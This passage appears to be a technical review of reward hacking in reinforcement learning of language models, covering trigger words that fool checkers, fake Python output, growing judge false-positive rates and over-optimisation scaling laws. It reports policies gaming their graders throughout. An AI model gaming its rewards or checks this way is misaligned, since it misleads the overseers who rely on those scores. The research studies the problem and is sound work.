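A policy could in principle exploit either word by adding it to an otherwise normal answer. This is roughly what happened with "Certainly": the policy opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. The Qwen policy solved 90.0% of problems when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91.0% for the policy trained with an error-free checker. It could still solve the problems, but training was no longer teaching it to do so reliably.

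With "python", the policy learned to write what usually accompanies the word, so it produced something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, which equals 79.637, it gave −33.054. Early in training, careful working was right only about a fifth of the time, while writing fake code was rewarded every time, so training made careful working less likely. The filter formula can't explain this outcome, because the checker still accepted every correct answer, and filtering alone would never have taken Qwen's accuracy below its initial 20.6%.

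To measure the difference between such triggers, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t:

C(t) = the average of A*(y) over all responses y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage a response would have got from an error-free grader. Take a group of four responses with one correct, so that the correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, C is about 0.58. If it appears in two wrong responses, C is −0.58. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the rest, even before anyone rewards the trigger itself.

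They then took about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained a separate policy with each phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Used the phrase at each addition |
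| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Used the phrase in correct working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeated the prompt over and over |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solved the problems without the phrase |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread and cause a plateau, even when they were rare at first, because the policy learned them along with correct working. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at first. If they were rare, they tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

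Gupta and Joshi summarise this as the loss of accuracy following the conditional advantage multiplied by the initial frequency. The results don't fully match that summary. "Let me verify" has a product between those of "reason step by" and "add the first", but it had a higher final reward than either. Egashira and colleagues treat the two quantities as separate factors, and their data fit that better.

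The phrase experiments also didn't test triggers as rare as the ones that matter most in practice. Even the rarest phrase appeared in one response in twenty, while Huang and colleagues' policy may have produced an answer of a single curly bracket only once in a million responses. Under the rule for rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage, the bracket should have disappeared. It probably persisted because that run was long and the bracket worked as a trigger on many different problems, whereas the phrase experiments lasted at most 300 steps.

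The outcome depends on the policy as well as the checker. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted near misses, the model's training collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, one part in 10,000, while the base models had only stalled. The researchers suggest that this model could already get nearly the right answer, so rewarding near misses put little pressure on it to improve.

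Making the trigger less reliable helped a lot. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy started to fall, then recovered after about step 100. When the word worked half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training looked almost normal. The likely reason is that using the trigger earned less reward than solving the sums once the policy got more than half of them right. The trigger would still have earned more at the very start, so the policy presumably learned arithmetic faster than it learned to use the trigger. Gupta and Joshi say that the conditional advantage was too low in this case, but that can't be the reason, because the error-free grader defines the conditional advantage and how often the trigger works doesn't affect it.

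Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with an error-free one on some of the steps. With one error-free step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. The "python" runs still collapsed at that rate, though slightly more slowly, and preventing the collapse took an error-free checker on every second step. In most of these runs the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%, even when the policy learned to do the task well. The policy wrote the trigger and also did the sum correctly. Because the faulty checker then gave every response full reward, the policy learned only from the error-free steps. Someone looking only at the false-positive rate would have thought these runs had failed.

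The broad pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Some systematic errors were harder to exploit, though. When the checker accepted any response within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, apparently because the policy could not easily control the length of its responses precisely.

### Stronger policies make less obvious mistakes

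A grader's error rate could also rise without any exploitation, because the policy gets better at its task. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then each judge all the solutions. The judge saw the problem and the full solution, but no reference answer. To compare the solvers fairly, the researchers calculated each judge's true-negative rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects, on problems that every solver had got wrong at least once.

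In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak solver, but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B, one of the strongest. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend, which also appeared in general knowledge and logical reasoning.

This is probably because weak models make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, whereas a strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues had another language model search the solutions for surface-level errors, and it found fewer in those from stronger solvers.

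Faulty answer keys could account for some of the drop. If a strong model's answer differs from the key, the key is more likely to be wrong, in which case a judge that accepts the solution is right. The researchers used a second grader to catch correct answers in unusual formats, but that doesn't fix errors in the key.

A higher false-positive rate doesn't necessarily mean more false positives. Suppose a policy improves from 60% wrong answers to 20%, while the judge's false-positive rate rises from 32% to 83%. The judge wrongly accepts about 19 responses in 100 at the start and 17 at the end. But it rejects a much smaller share of the wrong answers, so its scores are less useful for identifying them, which is a problem if the policy still has a lot to learn.

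This route matters much less for verifiers like Huang and colleagues', which receive only a final answer and a reference. Zhou and colleagues also compared different models rather than following one model through training.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) covers both routes with a theoretical upper bound on the difference between a learned reward model's average reward and the average true reward. The bound depends on the reward model's error on its own training data and on how far the policy's responses have moved away from those data. If the reward model is frozen, its error on those data stays constant, but the policy's responses can move further away as training goes on. Because this is only an upper bound, it allows the error to grow during training but doesn't imply that it will.

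### Has anyone measured the growth during training?

In their October 2026 survey, Gupta and Joshi suggest that tests on fixed responses may understate how many exploitable errors a policy finds, but add that "this has not been measured directly in RL". For verifiers that use a reference answer, they call the growth of errors a hypothesis, and their main evidence is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of 15 models.

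That verdict is too broad for judges that work without a reference. Zhou (2026) measured this kind of growth in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, which the survey doesn't cite. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Direct preference optimisation then made the accepted answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. After two rounds of this, Zhou used the original, frozen judge to grade wrong answers from before and after training.

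| Model size | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 65% | 89% |
| 8 billion | 44% | 93% |
| 14 billion | 60% | 89% |

On the full test set, the 4B model's accuracy stayed at about 20%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. The new wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, with incorrect arithmetic, rather than brackets or gibberish. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and changed nothing else, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

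Zhou also found that selection can produce the effect without training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and a judge picked the one it rated best. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points when it had one program to choose from and by 59 points when it had 16, although the chosen programs passed the real tests about as often (27% with one program, 29% with 16).

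The maths policies had to answer in a format that suppressed their reasoning, which kept their accuracy artificially low. When the 4B model could reason freely and got 84% of the problems right before training, the final gap between the grader's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy was only 9 points. That fits the two-prompt example, where the trigger took over only on the hard prompt. Even under conditions that favour growth, the false-positive rate doesn't always rise. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it rose in three of five runs and stayed flat in the other two.

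There is also evidence that rubric judges make more mistakes as training goes on. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, about 39% of the criteria that a weak judge newly credited early in training did not deserve credit, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end.

Other measurements found no growth in the grader's mistakes. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks, using the tasks' original tests as the grader. There are only about three of these tests per task, so they accept some faulty programs. Zhang used a second set of about 100 tests per task to identify suspect programs. In the main experiment, these made up 14.5% of the rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. The share also stayed flat in one of two other model families and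 declined in the other. When Zhang audited the suspect programs from the main experiment, only about half were actually wrong, because some of the extra tests were faulty.

The filter formula can explain a flat result. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of faulty program, and a faulty program that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct one, so training should do little to change the ratio between the two. The overall hacked share should then rise only if the harder tasks also have leakier tests. That may not have been the case, because Zhang found that the leakiness of a task's tests predicted where faulty programs would earn reward, and controlling for difficulty barely changed this relationship.

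Even so, the false-positive rate could have risen in these runs, because Zhang tracked the hacked share instead, which is the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the hacked share stays at 15% and every rejected program is wrong, an increase in the policy's acceptance rate from 50% to 60% raises the false-positive rate from 13% to 18%. Studies that report different measures can therefore seem to disagree about the same behaviour.

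*Calibrated Decision Rewards* also reports no growing gap between reward and truth. Its frozen judge had no reference answers, but its developers had adjusted its scores so that a score of 0.8 should mean an 80% chance of being correct. The policy's accuracy on a maths benchmark rose from 72.2% to 76.8% over 100 steps. The run was short and the improvement modest, so the policy may not have moved far enough to find the judge's weaknesses. One warning sign is that in a second experiment, which used only problems the policy mostly failed, the judge's scores averaged 0.28 although only 17% of the responses were correct.

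The survey's conclusion still seems right for learned verifiers that use a reference answer. Egashira and colleagues tracked the false-positive rate throughout training, but they studied errors they had added to a rule-based checker. Huang and colleagues trained against a learned verifier, but they reported only the gap between its reward and the oracle's. Researchers who already run an oracle alongside training could report the false-positive and false-negative rates separately with almost no extra work.

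## What does research on reward-model over-optimisation predict?

Researchers measured how policies exploit frozen reward models before they measured the same problem in verifiers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that as a policy's reward-model score increases, the true quality of its responses rises and then falls along a fairly simple curve. Later work has found the same curve in other settings, but training against a grader that only accepts or rejects responses won't necessarily produce it.

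### The gold-model experiment

Human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead.

1. The gold model marked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs that a policy had written.
2. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised a policy against one frozen proxy.
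4. They scored the resulting responses with the gold model, which played no part in the optimisation.

The gold model's preferences define quality in this experiment, so it is an oracle with no errors of its own.

They optimised in two ways. The first was best-of-n selection, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, an earlier algorithm related to GRPO. In both cases they measured how far the responses had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

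Two formulas fitted the average gold score, R, measured relative to the starting policy:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

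Suppose α is 1 for both methods, and β is 0.25 for best-of-n and 0.5 for reinforcement learning.

| d | KL divergence | Samples needed for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | out of reach | – | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | out of reach | – | −0.32 |

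Best-of-n peaks at d = 2 and loses all its gain by d = 4. Reinforcement learning peaks at about d = 2.7, with a score of 1.36, and keeps some of its gain until d = 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

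### What moves the peak?

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted proxies of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Small changes in β matter because the formula for the peak has β inside an exponential. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the best score from 1.36 to 1.79.

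More data also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence that stronger policies are no better at exploiting a grader. Zhou and colleagues' judges, by contrast, accepted many more wrong solutions from stronger models.

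Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why optimisation finds a grader's errors

Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of a response plus an unrelated error. The highest-scoring of many responses will probably be better than average, but its error will probably be positive too. If quality and error both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, then

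expected quality = score × Var(quality)/[Var(quality) + Var(error)].

When the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. Selecting for a high score therefore also selects for overestimates, even if the policy has learned nothing about the grader.

This effect can't produce a peak by itself, because in the formula a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses moving outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

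Quality can also decline if worse responses have more variable scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples, the higher average usually decides which answer wins. With many samples, only the extreme scores matter, and these increasingly belong to wrong answers. For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

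n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the mean scores for correct and wrong answers are 1 apart, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 260 samples. Reducing 1.3 to 1.2 raises this to about 270,000. The formula is approximate and doesn't give the exact best number of samples, but it shows that the result depends heavily on the grader's most extreme scores, which average accuracy barely reflects.

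### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy can't gain much reward without moving far from its starting point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption fails if the grader's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning roughly that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose the starting policy has a 1/t³ chance of writing a response that scores above t. A new policy could behave as before 99% of the time and write responses scoring above 1,000 the other 1%. This would raise the average score by more than 10, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead wrote responses scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average would still rise by more than 10, and the divergence would be 0.0003. If these scores are all error, the policy gains a large reward without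 improving in quality. If scores were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, moving 1% of responses above 1,000 would take a divergence of about 5,000.

The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared to have light tails. They also searched for strange inputs that one model would overrate, but using the best one 1% of the time would have added only about 0.02 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13. They proved that when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. They suggest that Gao and colleagues saw quality decline anyway because the errors were related to quality.

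The heavy-tailed problem can't arise when the reward is capped at 1, because a policy that changes 1% of its responses can raise its average reward from an accept/reject verifier by at most 0.01. A KL penalty should therefore have some effect on a rare trigger. If the starting policy produces the trigger once in a million responses to a prompt, always producing it requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. But the filter formula implies that the penalty discourages an equally rare correct answer just as much.

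*Correlated Proxies* gives a more general account. A proxy is reasonable if its reward correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the starting policy. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short journey times. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times. The cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, which speeds up traffic on the motorway but leaves the cars on the ramps stuck.

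The paper proves a lower bound on the change in true reward. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, and r as the correlation,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² divergence also measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average of p/p₀ − 1 over the new policy's responses, where p and p₀ are a response's probabilities under the new and old policies. Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9 under the old policy, and training has raised the average proxy reward by 2 of the old policy's standard deviations. The average true reward can't have fallen if χ² is below about 21.

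The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare triggers than KL divergence is. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100. The bound also holds for rewards of 0 and 1, so it applies to verifiers.

The paper's language-model experiment treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best χ² penalty to 16.94. These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, because stopping the unpenalised run early might also have avoided the drop. Both penalised scores also come from the best of several penalty strengths, and developers would find it hard to identify the best one without the true reward.

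### Does the curve appear elsewhere?

Direct preference optimisation and similar methods train a policy straight from preference pairs, with no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether over-optimisation still occurs with three of these methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

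The same rise and fall appeared. When the constraint on KL divergence was weak, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the methods. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a peak than for a particular formula.

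Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to preference data covering a tiny fraction of possible responses and leaving the rest almost unconstrained. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other the reverse. A policy that splits its probability equally between these two responses fits the data as well as possible, but so does a policy that always writes the third response, which nobody has judged.

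Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, returned to the question of data, where Gao and colleagues had found no clean law. Their theory treats the quality of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't help a policy find anything better than the best of 2M draws, which is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. Limiting the KL divergence to K imposes a second ceiling of √(2K). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

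√min(log M, K).

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and recorded the best average gold score they could get by using the proxy to select responses.

With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score and log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. The square root of M explained 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%. With the two larger proxies, also with error-free labels, √log M fit better than log M. The law also held when the researchers reweighted the sampled responses with the exponential formula for KL-penalised training instead of picking a single response.

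Extra data therefore helps only a little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √log M by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues suggest raising the limit on KL divergence in line with log M, since a lower limit wastes some of the data and a higher one risks over-optimisation. But their law gives only the height of the peak, not the decline after it. They also selected among a fixed policy's responses instead of training a policy, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning.

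### A grader that only accepts or rejects

Every grader in these experiments gives a score, or does something equivalent, so optimisation can always look for a response that scores even higher. An accept/reject verifier gives all accepted responses the same reward. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, worked out what this means for selection. Suppose a policy makes N independent attempts at a problem and submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

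(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N],

where s is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, and a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted.

Suppose 30% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 27% of attempts are both correct and accepted (a = 0.27), and 34% are accepted overall (s = 0.34). The chance of success is 27% with one attempt, 64% with four and 79% with sixteen. With more attempts it keeps rising towards 79.4%, the verifier's precision on that problem, so success under selection with an accept/reject verifier levels off and doesn't later decline.

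Precision tends to be lower on problems the policy rarely solves. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts who checked accepted answers found more errors among those that had taken more attempts. Across a set of problems, more sampling can therefore increase both the number solved and the share of accepted answers that are hacked.

A verifier that ranks candidates behaves like a reward model. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier scored computer programs and chose the one with the highest score. Its scores kept rising with more candidates, but the true quality of the chosen program peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104. When the choice depended on running the programs, quality was still rising at 2,048 candidates, where it reached 0.831.

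The contrast also appears in training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against various frozen, deliberately flawed graders. The policy had to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. The researchers could compute exactly which features of each request mattered, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

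One training reward gave a graded score for naming enough features to justify the decision, with no deduction for irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three would do. The training reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871. The graded score also did worse than the exact one in all ten replication runs, though the size of the loss varied.

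Another grader checked only whether the response gave the correct verdict, "allow" or "block". Almost every response soon passed, so all the responses in a group usually earned the same reward. As a result, 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy no training signal, and its true score ended at 0.714, about where it had started. Although the grader ignored nearly everything that mattered, its rewards did not push the policy towards worse explanations.

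Huang and colleagues' policy did get worse while training with an accept/reject grader, but probably for a different reason. A bracket earned no more reward than a correct answer, so the policy can't have been moving towards increasingly overrated responses. More likely, updates that reinforced the bracket on problems the policy couldn't solve also made the bracket more common on problems it could solve.

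### Why can verifier hacking begin so suddenly?

When a reward model gives numerical scores, every score has some error, so training favours overestimated responses from the first update, and a gap between training and oracle rewards can open early. In Huang and colleagues' work, however, the two rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations before diverging. An accept/reject verifier that makes few mistakes on ordinary answers gives the policy almost nothing to exploit until the policy produces an answer that triggers a false acceptance.

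Another reason reward-model curves are smooth is that they average over many questions. Curves for single questions are not smooth. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 responses, the one the proxy rated highest was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-rated of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the highest-rated of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. The proxy makes different mistakes on different questions, and these average out into a smooth curve. A bracket can work on every problem, so averaging over problems doesn't smooth out its spread.

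The choice of horizontal axis may also exaggerate the contrast, because Huang and colleagues plotted reward against iterations, whereas Gao and colleagues plotted it against KL divergence. If a policy can't solve a prompt and initially produces a trigger in one in a million responses, the divergence is 0.08 when the trigger appears in 1% of responses, 6.2 when it appears in half and 13.8 when it appears in all of them. The reward therefore rises fairly steadily when plotted against KL divergence, even if the change takes few iterations. The choice of axis can't fully explain the contrast, though, because the reward-model curves would also look gradual if plotted by iteration.

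Some hacking of language-model judges begins gradually. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added known biases to a rubric-based reward and reproduced six forms of hacking. Exploitation emerged slowly enough that the paper gives each onset as a range of training steps, and the timing varied widely between biases. Rubrics give partial credit, so a policy can probably exploit them a little at a time.

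The fitted laws are therefore little help in predicting when a policy will start to exploit a verifier. Gao and colleagues could extrapolate from the early part of a curve because it already contained information about the decline. If the training and oracle rewards are still equal at iteration 400, there is no decline to extrapolate from. Gao and colleagues also warned that more capable policies might deliberately manipulate a grader, and that sudden changes in behaviour could then break their trends. The bracket suggests that behaviour can also change suddenly without deliberate manipulation.

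Chance has a large effect on the timing too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited one. A policy that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner, and runs with identical settings reached it at different times. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five more with the same settings, the prediction was off by 23.5% on average.

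## When does exploitation reinforce itself, and when does it fade?

After a policy finds an exploit, the exploit can come to dominate its responses or disappear from them, even if the grader never changes. Two theories from late 2026 partly explain which happens. One is based on how common the exploit already is among accepted responses, and the other on how many prompts it works on.

### The condition for growth

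Moya and colleagues assume that the grader never rejects a correct response and that the policy follows the exact gradient of its average reward in infinitely small steps. Every response then belongs to one of three groups: correct responses (G), incorrect responses that the grader accepts (H, for "hacks") and rejected responses (N). If p_G, p_H and p_N are the groups' probabilities across all prompts, the acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the share of accepted responses that are hacks is q = p_H/p.

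Each group also has an average score vector, written s_G, s_H or s_N. It is the gradient of the group's log probability, with one entry for each weight in the policy. A small step along s_H raises the probability of hacks more than an equally small step in any other direction.

The condition for q to grow follows in five steps:

1. Let z = log(p_H/p_G), which rises exactly when q does. If training moves the weights along a vector g, then z changes at the rate (s_H − s_G)·g.
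2. Training follows the gradient of the acceptance rate, so g = p[(1 − q)s_G + q s_H].
3. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever raises p lowers p_N by the same amount. Therefore g also equals −(1 − p)s_N.
4. Multiplying the expression in step 2 by (1 − p), multiplying the one in step 3 by p, and adding them gives g = p(1 − p)[(s_G − s_N) + q(s_H − s_G)].
5. Substituting this into step 1 gives

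rate of change of z = p(1 − p) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²].

The factor p(1 − p) is positive, so the hacked share grows exactly when the expression in square brackets is above zero.

The first term in the brackets is *leakage*. The vector s_G − s_N is the direction that favours correct responses over rejected ones. Leakage is positive if moving in that direction also favours hacks over correct responses. Suppose rejected essays cite no sources, correct ones cite a few, and hacks cite dozens of invented ones. A policy that learns to cite more sources moves away from the rejected essays but also towards the hacks. Leakage is negative if the hacks lack whatever distinguishes correct responses from rejected ones, such as careful working.

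The second term is *hack bias*. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. This term is never negative, and it is the one that lets exploitation reinforce itself.

Suppose the squared distance ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 1 and leakage is −0.2. The expression in brackets is then q − 0.2. If hacks make up 10% of accepted responses, it equals −0.1 and their share shrinks, while at 30% it equals +0.1 and their share grows. The threshold is 20%, or in general −leakage/‖s_H − s_G‖². If leakage is positive, there is no threshold, and even the rarest hack becomes more common relative to correct responses. If leakage is below −1 in this example, the share of hacks shrinks however common they are.

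Hack bias is almost zero for a very rare exploit, such as the curly bracket that Huang and colleagues' policy eventually used for every problem. The exploit's early growth must have come from positive leakage or from lucky samples, which a theory of exact gradients leaves out. Hack bias therefore explains why an exploit accelerates better than it explains why one starts.

The policy can improve even as the hacked share q grows. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q), which still rises if the acceptance probability p rises fast enough. It falls only when p times the rate of increase of q exceeds (1 − q) times the rate of increase of p.

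### Three starting points

Moya and colleagues tested the condition in a contextual bandit, a simple learning problem in which the policy makes one choice per prompt. Each of the eight prompts had 48 possible responses, divided equally among the three groups. The policy had only four weights, shared across all prompts, so the researchers could compute every gradient exactly. The grader initially accepted two thirds of the policy's responses.

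At the start of these runs, leakage was −1 and the squared distance between s_H and s_G was 4, so the threshold was a hacked share of 25%.

| Initial hacked share | Hack bias | Leakage plus hack bias | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | −0.6 | rose |
| 30% | 1.2 | +0.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | 2.0 | +1.0 | fell throughout |

Acceptance rose in all three runs, so the training reward alone would not have distinguished them. The run that started at 30% is the easiest to misread, because correctness improved at first while the hacked share was already growing. Leakage stayed near −1 in that run while hack bias increased, which shifted the balance further towards hacks.

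Rejected responses also affected the outcome, although they earned no reward. On one feature of the responses, hacks averaged +1 and correct responses averaged −1. The researchers kept the initial hacked share at 30% and changed only the average for rejected responses. When that average was −1.5, the policy moved towards the hacks as it moved away from the rejected responses, and correctness soon fell. When it was +0.5, the policy moved away from the hacks as it moved from the rejected responses towards the correct ones, and correctness rose throughout. Two policies can therefore start with the same grader, acceptance rate and hacked share, and still end up with very different correctness.

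### Why growth may not continue

The condition describes only the direction of change at the policy's current weights. Changes in the weights also change the score vectors, and this moves the threshold. An exploit above the threshold now may be below it later, even if its share has not fallen.

Growth also slows as the grader accepts nearly everything, because p(1 − p) approaches zero. Moya and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible responses, one from each group and each with its own weight. The threshold in this case is 50%, so whichever accepted response is more common gains on the other. If the grader accepts half of the policy's responses at the start and hacks make up 60% of those, the hacks' share of accepted responses rises to only about 83% by the time acceptance reaches 99%. Further training would keep raising it, but very slowly.

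The reweighting formula for KL-penalised training would have kept the hacked share at 60% in this example. But gradient steps reinforce a common response more than a rare one with the same reward, because the policy produces it more often.

Practical training also differs from the theory by estimating gradients from samples, taking steps of finite size and often using an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. The bandit runs stayed close to the theory, but they used exact gradients and small steps, so they don't show that training a language model would do the same. Nobody has measured the threshold for a large language model, so we can't yet use the condition to tell whether a particular hacked share is safe.

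### Prompts can push an exploit up or down

A policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its responses to others. Moya and colleagues average over all the prompts, which hides this effect. Li and colleagues study it directly.

Suppose the grader accepts a certain wrong response on some prompts and rejects it on the rest. If the overall pass rate is V, an accepted response scores 1 − V above the average and a rejected one scores V below it. Each prompt that accepts the wrong response therefore pushes its probability up, and each prompt that rejects it pushes its probability down. If the policy gives this response equally often on every prompt and updates carry over equally between them, the net push is proportional to

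u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V,

where u is the fraction of prompts that accept the response. Suppose an exploit works on 60% of prompts. When the pass rate is 40%, the net push is +0.2, so the exploit spreads. Once the pass rate has risen to 80%, the push is −0.2 and the exploit declines. Training can thus amplify an exploit early on and suppress it later.

Training never penalizes an exploit that works on every prompt, though it reinforces the exploit less as the pass rate rises.

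Real policies are less uniform, so the full formula weights each prompt by how often the policy writes the wrong response there and how strongly an update on that prompt carries over to others. Prompts where the policy never writes the wrong response can't make that response less likely. The formula therefore uses the weighted share of prompts where the verifier accepts the response, which can differ greatly from the unweighted fraction. It leaves out some effects, including part of the influence that learning correct answers has on wrong ones.

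### The multiplication experiment

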